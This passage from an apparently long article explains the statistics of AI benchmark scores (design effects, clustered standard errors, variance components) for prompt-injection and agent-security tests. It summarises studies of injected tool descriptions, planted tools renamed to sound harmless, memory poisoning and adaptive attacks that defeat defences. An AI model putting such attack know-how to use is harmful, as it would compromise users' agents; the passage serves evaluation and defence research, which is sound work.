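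Oh accepts that an average is often good enough for choosing a model, but not for claiming that the model is better in general. For example, someone who picks a chemistry tutor by its overall MMLU score may get one that is weak at chemistry. Similarly, a low average attack success rate gives little assurance to a company whose agent mostly pays bills, if the attacks succeed mainly on bill-paying tasks.

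### Whether more tasks add evidence

Oh doubts that writing more tasks increases what a benchmark score can support. Tasks in the same benchmark often share sources, formats and design choices, so an additional one may add little new. As evidence, Oh recomputed the MMLU results with as few as 7 of the 57 subjects and found that the share of pairs failing a check stayed about the same.

This experiment is weak evidence for the concern about similar tasks, though the concern is reasonable. Oh's checks measure how uneven a lead is, and an uneven lead tends to stay uneven however many tasks the evaluators sample, even if the tasks are independent. Oh also reports significance tests, which do depend on the number of tasks. On MMLU, 75% of pairs differed significantly, compared with 9% and 7% on the two leaderboards with only eight datasets each. The leaderboards differ in other ways, but we would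 expect this gap if more tasks add evidence.

Hardy and colleagues provide a better test of when additional tasks stop helping. They analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks, and asked how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models. Researchers call the program that runs an agent, such as Codex or Claude Code, its *scaffold*. Hardy and colleagues define reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models:

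reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance between models, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. T measures how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task, S measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and R is the remaining variation. As t grows, the terms with T and R shrink towards zero, but S/s stays the same. In nine of the benchmarks, which had between 33 and 307 tasks, evaluators had used only two or three scaffolds. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1.

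This limit applies to rankings of models across scaffolds. For a fixed combination of model and scaffold, which is what a company installs, there is no S/s term, and reliability was already between 0.94 and 0.99. The result also doesn't mean that a 6-task test set is large enough, since the smallest of those nine benchmarks had 33 tasks.

The variety of tasks made a larger difference than their number. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. The same reasoning applies within a benchmark. Adding thirty errands in the same few mailboxes would narrow the margin of error for errands in those mailboxes, but a reader would learn more about other mailboxes from a few errands set in new ones.

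## Correlation within tasks and the effective sample size

In the running example, the margin around a 20% score is ±1.8 points if the 60 rows of each task are independent and about ±14 points if they always have the same result. To find where a real benchmark's margin falls between these extremes, evaluators have to measure how closely the results within a task agree.

### How alike two rows of a task are

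Suppose attacks succeed in 20% of a model's rows. An evaluator picks an errand at random, looks at one of its rows and sees that the attack succeeded. If rows were independent, any other row of that errand would still have a 20% chance of success. But the success is probably a sign that this errand is easy to attack, which raises the chance for another row to, say, 44%. A failure would suggest that the errand is hard to attack and might lower the chance to 14%.

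The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the correlation between two rows of the same group. For yes/no results, it equals the difference between those two chances, which here is 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30. At ρ = 0, one row gives no information about the others, and at ρ = 1 it determines them all. Statisticians call the group a *cluster*, so each task in the running example is a cluster of 60 rows.

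ρ is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. The previous section described a benchmark in which attacks succeed 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. The tasks' true success rates each lie 0.2 from the average, so their variance is 0.04. The total variance is 0.16, which makes ρ 0.25. At ρ = 0.3, the true success rates of the errands would have a standard deviation of about 22 points.

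Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points to a sign of this correlation in a published safety test. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports a test of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. Anthropic flagged four of the prompts, and on one of them the model went wrong in about half of its responses. The card gives the number of flagged prompts but not of flagged responses, so a reader can calculate the rate per prompt (1.2%, 95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%) but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

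### The design effect

The variance of an average contains a term for every pair of rows that tend to go together. With ρ, those terms are easy to write down. Take one task with m rows, each with variance σ², which is p(1 − p) for yes/no results. The sum of the m rows has m variances. It also has m(m − 1) pair terms, counting each pair in both orders, and each of them is ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the task's average:

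[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If a benchmark has G tasks, all independent of one another and all with m rows, averaging over them divides the variance by G. Since the total number of rows is n = G × m, the result is

variance of the score = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for independent rows. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Dividing the row count by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent rows that would give the same precision:

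effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The design effect comes from survey research. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. Interviewing ten people from one village is cheaper than interviewing one person from each of ten villages, but neighbours tend to be alike, so the cheaper survey is less precise. The design effect measures how much precision it loses.

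Experimenters make a related mistake when they count correlated observations as independent ones. In 1984 the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this *pseudoreplication*, and found it in nearly half of the published field experiments he reviewed that used statistical tests. In one of his examples, an ecologist compares how fast leaves rot at different depths of a lake by sinking a group of leaf bags at one spot in shallow water and another group at one spot in deep water. More bags make the comparison between the two spots more precise, but there is still only one spot at each depth, and the spots may differ for reasons other than depth.

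For one model in the running example, with 30 tasks, 60 rows per task and a 20% attack success rate, the formulas give:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective rows | 95% margin | Upper limit on effective rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1,800 | ±1.8 points | none |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 261 | ±4.9 points | 300 |
| 0.3 | 18.7 | 96 | ±8.0 points | 100 |
| 0.6 | 36.4 | 49 | ±11.1 points | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | ±14.3 points | 30 |

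Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice by eye, makes the margin more than twice as wide.

### Why more rows stop helping

The last column of the table comes from dividing the top and bottom of the effective sample size by m:

effective sample size = G / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

As evaluators add rows to each task, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero, so the effective sample size approaches G/ρ but never reaches it. With 30 tasks and ρ = 0.3, the limit is 100.

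The running example is already close to that limit. Doubling the rows per task to 120 would raise the effective sample size only from 96 to 98. Doubling the tasks to 60 would produce the same total of 3,600 rows, but it would raise the effective sample size to 193 and cut the margin from ±8.0 to ±5.7 points. With the original 30 tasks, cutting the rows per task from 60 to 10 would reduce the total from 1,800 rows to 300 and widen the margin only to ±8.7 points.

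*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on human ratings of AI models, turns the formula round to find how many rows a single cluster needs in order to be worth n₀ independent ones:

rows needed = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, a task needs 4 rows to count as two independent rows and 21 to count as three. No number of rows is enough to count as four, because the denominator of the fraction is then negative.

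### Correlations that researchers have measured

The size of ρ depends on what the rows of a cluster share. It tends to be high when a program generates questions from a template. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics, has many versions of each problem with different names and numbers. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on it and estimated ρ at 0.74 for problems from the same template. Scores on random sets of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten problems from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, but it contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with ten.

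In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules written by experts. They estimate that these are equivalent to about 130 independent questions, which implies a ρ of about 0.9 and margins of error about seven times as wide as the ordinary formula gives.

Repeated judgements of the same answer are similarly redundant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each answer in the VerifyBench benchmark ten times. It found values of ρ between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

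Looser groups have much lower correlations. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Across 129 systems, Qiu found a median ρ of 0.034 for tasks from the same project, and an even lower one after adjusting for task difficulty. Still, 40 tasks from two projects were only about as informative as 26 tasks drawn at random.

A small ρ can matter if the clusters are large, because the design effect multiplies ρ by m − 1. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the correlation within the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge with about 859 questions per subject. For the differences between closely ranked models, the median ρ was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. The design effect was 31.5 for one pair of models whose difference was concentrated in a few subjects.

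None of these figures is for an attack success rate. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found none that reported how correlated the results behind a harm rate were. Kaur recommends publishing ρ, or at least an upper bound on it, along with the number of responses per prompt and the effective sample size. Until developers do so, readers have to try a range of values for ρ, as in the table above.

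### Miller's clustered standard error

Evaluators who have the row-level results don't need to estimate ρ at all. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, a method from the social sciences that adds up the pair terms directly:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of rows, s_ic is the score of row i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score over all rows. The three sums cover every ordered pair of different rows in the same cluster, and the formula multiplies the two scores' differences from the average. The product is positive if both scores are above the average or both are below it, and negative if they are on opposite sides. Dividing by n² puts the total on the same scale as the variance of the average.

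Suppose the overall attack success rate is 20%, but the attack succeeds in all 60 rows of one errand. Each row is 0.8 above the average, so each of the 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, for a total of 2,266. An errand on which the attack always fails contributes 3,540 × 0.04, or 142. If the attack succeeds in 12 of an errand's 60 rows, which matches the overall rate, the positive and negative products nearly cancel and the total is −9.6.

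With six errands at 100% and 24 at 0%, the pair terms add up to 16,992. Dividing by 1,800² gives 0.00524, about 59 times the ordinary variance of 0.000089. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.073, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of ±14.3 points. If the rows within errands were independent, the pair terms would tend to cancel and leave roughly the ordinary standard error.

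Unlike the simple design effect, the formula also works when tasks have different numbers of rows or some tasks are more consistent than others. When every task has the same number of rows, evaluators can instead average the rows of each task and treat the 30 averages as 30 observations, which gives the same answer apart from a small correction.

Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below is the question count divided by the square of the ratio:

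| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Effective questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is only about a third as large. It has fewer passages, more questions on each, and apparently a much higher correlation within passages (roughly 0.5, against 0.1 for RACE-H). On this evidence, Miller concluded that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension benchmarks were probably too narrow.

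Miller therefore advises evaluators to give the number of clusters beside the number of questions whenever they report a clustered standard error. A reader who sees "9,622 questions" will expect a very precise score, but the score may be less precise than that because the questions fall into 588 clusters. When clusters are about equal in size, the cluster count is also a rough lower limit on the effective sample size, since even perfectly correlated rows are worth one observation per cluster. In the running example with ρ = 0.3, the entry would read "20% (SE 4.1), 1,800 rows, 30 tasks".

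### An interval twelve times as wide

The gap between the two calculations can become very large when evaluators run a few tasks many times. For example, *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a robotics benchmark that measures how well AI models control a simulated robot arm after a change in the equipment, such as a moved camera or a worn gripper. The benchmark, which is not a safety test, has 40 tasks, and each run of a task is an episode.

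At the middle of five severity levels, eight models completed 168,000 episodes and succeeded in 76.7% of them. If the episodes were independent, the 95% interval would run from 76.5% to 76.9%. Cui and colleagues instead used a *bootstrap* over tasks, repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random with replacement and recalculating the success rate each time. This gave an interval from 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times as wide.

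By that measure, the 168,000 episodes were equivalent to about 1,200 independent ones. Under the design effect formula, this implies a correlation of only about 0.03 between two episodes of the same task. The correlation is low partly because those episodes also differ in the model and the equipment fault, which both add variance within a task. But each task has about 4,200 episodes, so even this weak correlation multiplies the variance of the estimate by around 140.

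### Choosing between rows, tasks, families and sources

The analysis so far treats each task as one cluster and assumes no correlation between tasks. Often the groups are nested, with rows inside tasks, tasks inside families and perhaps several families from one source. Evaluators then have to decide which level to cluster at.

Suppose the 30 errands share six mailboxes, with five errands in each. Two rows from the same errand have a correlation of 0.3, and two rows from different errands in the same mailbox have a correlation of 0.1. Each row now has 59 partners in its own errand and 240 in the mailbox's other four errands, so the design effect is

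1 + 59 × 0.3 + 240 × 0.1 = 42.7

The effective sample size is 42, and the margin is ±12.1 points. Clustering by errand would give a smaller margin, ±8.0 points, because it leaves out the correlation between errands.

Qiu advises clustering at the level that still varies under the evaluation's design, meaning whatever would be different if someone built the benchmark again. Another team writing email errands would presumably set up its own mailboxes, so the mailbox should be the cluster. If the score is meant only for a company with exactly these six mailboxes, the mailboxes would stay the same, so the errand should be the cluster. Abadie and colleagues reasoned about states in the same way.

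A high ρ is therefore not enough to make a group the right cluster. Qiu divides MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each sample drew from only 12 combinations, ρ was 0.40 and the design effect roughly predicted the extra spread in scores. But when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the ordinary interval was wide enough and contained the true score 99% of the time. Likewise, if a safety benchmark always has ten fraud tasks and ten harassment tasks, a difference in scores between the two types does not make the overall score less certain.

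The choice of level also affects published safety results. In *MEMFORM*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) test attacks on an agent's long-term memory, such as feeding it false records of past jobs so that it learns the wrong lesson. They had a language model write scenarios, kept 235, and used a program to turn these into 1,016 cases covering five kinds of attack. Some cases have several test questions, which are not independent of each other, so they resampled whole cases to calculate intervals.

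Cases built from the same scenario may not be independent either. This should matter little for any single kind of attack, which seems to have at most about one case per scenario, but it could matter for the average over all five. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the separate success rates have margins of about ±6 to ±8 points, and their average is 58.8% with a margin of about ±3, which is what you get if the five results are independent. If scenarios vulnerable to one kind of attack were always equally vulnerable to the others, the margin would be nearly ±7. Resampling whole scenarios would show where the margin lies between these two values.

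When evaluators are unsure which level to cluster at, the higher one is usually safer. If they put each mailbox's 300 rows in one cluster, Miller's formula includes every pair of rows from that mailbox, whether or not they share an errand. But this leaves fewer clusters, and with only six the interval becomes unreliable. Some benchmarks also aren't nested. Each AgentDojo pair belongs to both a user task and an attacker goal, so the results have two crossed sources of correlation.

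### When nobody has labelled the groups

Many benchmarks list prompts without recording which ones came from the same template or idea. Evaluators can group a few dozen prompts by hand. For longer lists, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that infers the groups from the prompts' text.

They began with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. To see whether prompts form groups, they used the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. It was above 0.6 for all 15 sets of prompts they examined. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.66 for three parts of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 0.73 to 0.88 for four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that scans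 models for vulnerabilities.

The model doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance. It works in four steps:

1. Draw a possible number of clusters at random, on average about half the number of prompts.
2. Divide the prompts into that many clusters by the similarity of their embeddings.
3. Assume that all prompts in a cluster have the same attack success rate, and estimate that rate from their pooled runs.
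4. Average the clusters' rates, with each cluster counting equally.

The procedure repeats these steps 10,000 times and gives more weight to groupings that fit the observed successes and failures. Grouping an attack that always works with one that never works therefore has little influence on the result.

Llewellyn and colleagues tried this on the four Garak sets, which have 36 to 64 prompts each. They ran every prompt 25 times on two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Their model's average error in predicting held-out results was 4% to 73% lower than that of methods that ignore the groups. It also improved the log predictive density, a measure of how much probability a method gives to the results that occur, by about 20 to 450 units. There were 1.3 to 5.6 times as many prompts as inferred clusters.

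Counting clusters equally can also change the comparison between models. One set of Garak prompts is designed to make a model output control codes that can disrupt a terminal. Averaged over prompts, the attack success rate was 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. Averaged over the inferred clusters, the rates were 26% and 24%. With clusters labelled by hand, they were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. Much of Mamba's apparent weakness came from large groups of similar prompts, which have more weight in the average over prompts.

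Some of the new intervals are narrower than the ones they replace, so they need careful reading. For Mamba on the control-code attacks, the ordinary interval ran from 22% to 40%, and the new one runs from 24% to 28%. The statistical model averages over the clusters in the benchmark and leaves out the variation that a new set of clusters would add, so its interval is closer to a margin for benchmark accuracy than to one for generalized accuracy. Evaluators who want a margin for generalized accuracy could use the inferred clusters in Miller's formula.

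Embeddings also measure whether prompts read alike, but prompts can have similar results for other reasons. In the jailbreak data that Tehabsim and colleagues studied, a detector monitoring Llama 3 missed nearly all of 850 different requests because of the suffix attached to them. Grouping those requests by topic would produce many clusters, from fraud to violence, even though the detector missed them for the same reason.

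## What extra models, conditions, attacks and repeats add

The design effect uses one correlation for every pair of rows in a task, but some pairs are more alike than others. Two repeats of the same attack under the same defence are nearly the same experiment, while two rows with different attacks share only the task. Evaluators can split the variance of a row into *variance components*, one for each factor, to see which components shrink as they add tasks, attacks or repeats.

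### Repeats

Suppose a benchmark has one attack and one condition, so the rows of a task differ only by repeat. Each task has a true success rate x, and each run comes out as 1 or 0 around that rate. The variance of a row then has two parts. The first is the variance of x between tasks, and the second is the run-to-run variance, which is x(1 − x) averaged over the tasks. With n tasks and K repeats of each, averaging the repeats shrinks only the second part:

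variance of the score = [between-task variance + run-to-run variance/K] / n

Miller works through a case in which the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-task variance is then 1/12 and the run-to-run variance is 1/6. Compared with a single run per task, K repeats multiply the variance of the score by

(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / (1/12 + 1/6) = (1 + 2/K)/3

Two repeats cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half and six cut it by five ninths. More repeats can't bring the variance below a third of its single-run value, so the standard error can't fall below about 58% of its single-run value.

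The factor is ρ + (1 − ρ)/K, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, and Miller's even spread corresponds to ρ = 1/3. If most tasks nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, ρ is higher and repeats reduce the variance less. Four repeats cut it by 30% at ρ = 0.6 but by only 7.5% at ρ = 0.9.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,650 runs of several models on GAIA, an agent benchmark of 165 tasks for general-purpose assistants, with about ten repeats per task and setting. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time.

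Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to remove run-to-run noise. In a true/false test whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so every rate above 50% becomes 100% and every rate below 50% becomes zero. The run-to-run variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats cannot reduce it. The average score can also change. If the rates are spread evenly between one third and 1, it rises from 67% at the normal temperature to 75% at zero.

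### Data noise and prediction noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts of the variance on many benchmarks, calling the part due to the choice of questions *data noise* and the part due to run-to-run variation *prediction noise*. The main results are about the difference between two models that answer the same questions, where prediction noise is usually larger. On MATH-500, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model, prediction noise was about twice the data noise. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about six times the data noise. In that case, averaging 36 answers per task would cut the standard error of the difference to about a quarter.

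That is a much larger gain than Miller's formula allows for a single score. Subtracting one model's result from another's on the same question removes most of the effect of the question's difficulty but leaves the run-to-run noise of both models, which repeats reduce. A single model's score still contains all the variation in difficulty. Repeats therefore help much more when comparing two similar models than when measuring one.

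Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models' scores must differ by about 12 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, given one answer per problem and no pairing. Either pairing the results or averaging many answers per problem reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Wang's results also support Miller's warning about temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but the larger part of it was data noise at 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8.

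When there are few repeats, the average of K runs on a task still contains run-to-run noise, so the task averages vary more than the true success rates do. Evaluators can correct for this by subtracting the run-to-run variance divided by K from the variance of the task averages. With five answers per question on MATH-500, leaving out the correction gave an error of about 70% in the data variance for a pair of models, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions doesn't reduce this error because it goes in the same direction for every question.

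All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and Wang does not account for clusters of related questions. The ratios may differ for attack success rates.

### Models

Testing extra models doesn't make any one model's score more precise. In the running example, a company that installs one of the five models has 1,800 rows about that model, and the other 7,200 rows are about models it isn't using.

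Those rows do help estimate the average over all five models, but less than their number suggests, because every model is tested on the same 30 tasks. Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy tend to do well and badly on the same questions. If the same is true of attacks, the second model's results partly repeat what the first model's showed about the tasks.

Extra models are mainly useful for comparing models, but they also help evaluators understand individual tasks. If an attack succeeds against all five models on one errand and against only one model on another, the first errand probably has either a general weakness that attackers can exploit or a fault in its scoring.

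### Two crossed lists

Suppose a crossed benchmark such as AgentDojo has U user tasks and V attacker goals, and evaluators run every pair once. The result of user task u with goal v can be written as

y = μ + a(u) + b(v) + e(u,v)

Here μ is the overall success rate, a(u) is how much user task u raises or lowers it, and b(v) is the same for goal v. The remainder e(u,v) includes the effect of that particular pair and the run-to-run noise.

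Averaging over all UV pairs gives μ, plus the average of U values of a, the average of V values of b, and the average of UV values of e. If these are all independent, their variances add up:

variance of the score = σ²u/U + σ²v/V + σ²e/(UV)

Only the last term shrinks in proportion to the number of pairs. The first depends only on the number of user tasks and the second only on the number of goals.

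AgentDojo's Banking suite has 16 user tasks and 9 goals, which make 144 pairs. Suppose attacks succeed in 30% of them, so the variance of one result is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose also that 15% of this variance comes from the user tasks, 35% from the goals and 50% from the remainder. These shares are invented, but goals can matter a great deal. Alizadeh and colleagues changed only which data the attacker asked for, and the success rate against one model went from 93% to zero. With the assumed shares,

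0.0315/16 + 0.0735/9 + 0.105/144 = 0.00197 + 0.00817 + 0.00073 = 0.01087

The standard error is the square root of the score's variance, 0.01087, or about 10.4 percentage points. Treating the 144 pairs as independent would give 3.8 points. Dividing the variance of a single pair, 0.21, by 0.01087 gives about 19, so the suite is only as informative as about 19 independent pairs.

The nine goals account for three quarters of the variance. Doubling the goals to 18 would lower the standard error to 8.0 points, while doubling the user tasks to 32 would lower it only to 9.8, although both produce 288 pairs. Repeats reduce only the run-to-run part of the remaining variance, so even unlimited repeats could not bring the standard error below 10.1.

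The answer also depends on which of the two lists stands for a larger set, as opposed to being the complete set of interest:

| What the score is meant to cover | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| Similar user tasks and similar goals | 10.4 points |
| These 16 user tasks, similar goals | 9.4 points |
| Similar user tasks, these 9 goals | 5.2 points |
| These 16 user tasks and these 9 goals | at most 2.7 points |

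The second row of the table applies to a bank that knows exactly what its agent does but not what attackers will want. Knowing its own user tasks helps the bank very little.

Evaluators can estimate the shares from the results. The variance of the nine goals' average success rates is roughly σ²v + σ²e/16, so subtracting an estimate of the second term gives an estimate of σ²v. With only nine goals, this estimate will be rough. The same method works for the user tasks.

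### Attacks as a sample or a fixed list

Attack templates are also crossed with tasks, since evaluators run each template on every task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, offers a useful way to decide whether to treat such a factor as random or fixed. Messing treats test items and prompt wordings as random because the benchmark could have used others and the score is meant to cover those too. Models and temperatures are fixed because researchers choose particular ones and want to know about those.

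By this reasoning, the five attacks in the running example are a fixed list if the claim is about those five, as when a developer wants to know whether an update still blocks five known templates. The same attacks are a sample if the claim is about attacks of that kind, including wordings nobody has tried.

Take one model with no defence, which has 30 × 5 × 4 = 600 rows, and an attack success rate of 20%. Suppose 30% of the variance comes from tasks, 10% from attacks, 20% from combinations of task and attack, and 40% from run-to-run noise. The table shows the standard error now and after doubling one factor at a time, which always gives 1,200 rows:

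| Design | Attacks are a sample | Attacks are a fixed list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 tasks, 5 attacks, 4 repeats | 7.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 8 repeats | 7.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 attacks | 5.8 points | a different list |
| 60 tasks | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |

If the attacks are a sample, adding attacks improves the score's precision more than adding tasks, even though attacks account for only a tenth of the variance. With only five attacks, their share of the variance is divided by 5, while the tasks' share is divided by 30. If the attacks are a fixed list, adding five more changes what the score measures, because it becomes an average over ten attacks. That average may be higher or lower for reasons unrelated to the model.

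Attacks, like tasks, are not drawn at random, so treating them as a random sample has the same weakness. An average over attacks describes an attacker who picks a method without learning from the results.

### When one successful attack is enough

Evaluators can model a more persistent attacker by counting a task as broken if any of the attacks succeeds. The gap between this score and the average over rows depends on whether the attacks tend to succeed together. Suppose each of five attacks succeeds 20% of the time on a task. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) if their results are independent, but 20% if they always succeed or fail together.

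Under this rule, each task gives one result however many attacks evaluators try, so extra attacks don't increase the sample size. Apart from noise in new runs, they can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. The same is true of repeats if a success on any repeat counts.

Zhang and colleagues show how far the score can rise. Their scores for seven fixed templates already follow this rule, and they then added two automated attackers that adapt to the model. One learns short additions to a template by reinforcement learning, and the other is an AI agent that writes, tests and rewrites whole templates. On DirectInject, their benchmark of 56 pairs of document and goal, the success rates were:

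| Model and form of input | Seven fixed templates | Worst case with adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, text | 17.9% | 98.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, image (the defence) | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, text | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, image (the defence) | 0.0% | 17.8% |

The defence appears to stop every attack on both models when tested with the seven fixed templates. It still helps a great deal against the adaptive attacks but does not appear to stop all of them, which repeating the fixed templates a thousand times would not have revealed.

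For AgentDojo's Banking suite, Zhang and colleagues also hired seven experts, who spent 144 hours writing attacks at a cost of about $20,000. They pooled the experts' attacks with the automated ones. On GPT-5.4 mini, at least one attack worked in 83.3% of pairs with text and 31.0% with images, which match 35 and 13 out of 42 pairs. Pooling the attacks makes the 31.0% a more realistic measure of what an attacker could do, but it still rests on 42 pairs. Its ordinary margin of error is about ±14 points, which doesn't account for user tasks and goals shared between pairs.

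Evaluators who report a worst-case score therefore need to describe how they searched for it, including how many attacks they tried, how many times they ran each one, and whether the attacker could adapt.

### Conditions

Conditions usually form a fixed list. The running example has three (no defence, a warning and a filter) because someone wants to know how each performs. Running the warning and filter conditions doesn't make the no-defence score more precise. Averaging over all three gives a success rate for a mixture of settings that probably no company uses.

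Running the same tasks under different conditions can, however, show that a score depends on those conditions, which adding rows under one condition cannot do. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) used 28,904 runs on three benchmarks to measure how much an attack success rate changes when only the wording the agent sees changes. They kept the task, harmful action, environment and scoring rules the same.

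The largest effects were on Agent Security Bench, which offers the agent a tool planted by an attacker and counts the attack as successful if the agent uses it. Many of the tools have names that give them away, such as DNSPoisoning. In the main test, the researchers gave 32 of the 36 tools harmless-sounding names, so DNSPoisoning became DNSConfiguration. They also tried small changes in formatting, milder descriptions, milder names and descriptions together, and a more concrete version of the user's task. Including the original, this made six versions:

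36 tools × 5 tasks × 6 versions × 3 repeats = 3,240 runs per model

Each version has 540 runs per model. The main measure counts an attack as successful only if the agent uses the tool without refusing at any point. With the new names, the success rate on GPT-5-mini rose by 11.67 points, from 36.67% to 48.34% (95% interval 4.44 to 19.07 points). On Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose by 13.21 points, from 20.85% to 34.06%. Formatting changes and milder descriptions had no clear effect on this measure. The increase on GPT-5-mini does not depend on any single tool, since it stays between 9.90 and 12.95 points when any one of the 36 is left out.

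The interval shows how to count rows for a condition. Treating the two versions as separate sets of 540 independent runs gives a margin of about ±5.9 points for the difference. The published margin is about ±7.3 because the researchers made two adjustments with opposite effects. They narrowed the interval by comparing each tool with itself under the two names, which removes differences in how tempting the tools are. They also treated all runs of a tool as one cluster because those runs share the same new name, which widens the interval if some names matter much more than others.

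For the renaming, clustering had the larger effect. For the formatting change, the measured effect was −1.67 points and the interval runs only from −4.44 to 0.74, less than half as wide as the simple calculation would give. The same tools and number of runs can therefore produce an interval wider or narrower than the simple one, depending on how unevenly the change affects the tools. A rule of thumb based on the number of rows can't predict which it will be.

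The second benchmark, MCPTox, hides the malicious instruction in the description of a tool with an ordinary name. The researchers made the names more threatening and ran 203 cases in nine versions, with three repeats, on each of two models. The success rate on GPT-5-mini fell by 11.00 points, from 32.02% to 21.02%. But the threatening names were also longer and had a different format. An extra condition with harmless names of the same length and format lowered the rate by 8.54 points, so most of the drop may have little to do with threatening words.

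Two of the nine MCPTox versions happened to be identical character for character, so the difference between their scores is a direct check on run-to-run noise. On GPT-5-mini, one had a success rate 0.99 points below the original benchmark's, and the other 3.12 points below. Repeats alone can therefore produce a gap of about two points with 609 planned runs per version.

On AgentDojo, adding threatening words to a tool that the attack needs changed the success rate on GPT-4o-mini by −0.50 points (interval −3.65 to 2.51). The test paired 40 user tasks with four attacker goals, giving 160 pairs. The researchers treated each pair as a cluster, which leaves out the variation between goals, so the interval applies better to these four goals than to others.

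An interval calculated from the rows can't account for a disturbance that affects a whole condition, and the same AgentDojo experiment may have had one. On harmless tasks that needed the renamed tool, the agent's success rate fell by 5.36 points. But it rose by 5.24 points (interval 3.51 to 7.03) on tasks that didn't use the tool, although nothing relevant to those tasks had changed. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that the company's model may have drifted during the experiment, and they treat the fall as only suggestive.

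How to report such results depends on who controls the wording. On Agent Security Bench, the attacker names the tool and can just as easily choose a harmless name, so the researchers argue that the original benchmark understates what an attacker can achieve. When the attacker controls the wording, they recommend also reporting the highest success rate across the versions. If the benchmark's designers control the wording, the change in the score measures how much it depends on an arbitrary choice. One limitation is that the researchers didn't independently check whether the new names still described the same tools. An agent might reasonably use a tool called DNSConfiguration where it would have no use for one called DNSPoisoning. The researchers also designed a separate set of harmless names that matched the originals more closely in length and format, but they didn't run that comparison because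 only 10 of the 30 names that met the matching requirements passed a blind check of whether they still described the same tool.

### Estimating all the components together

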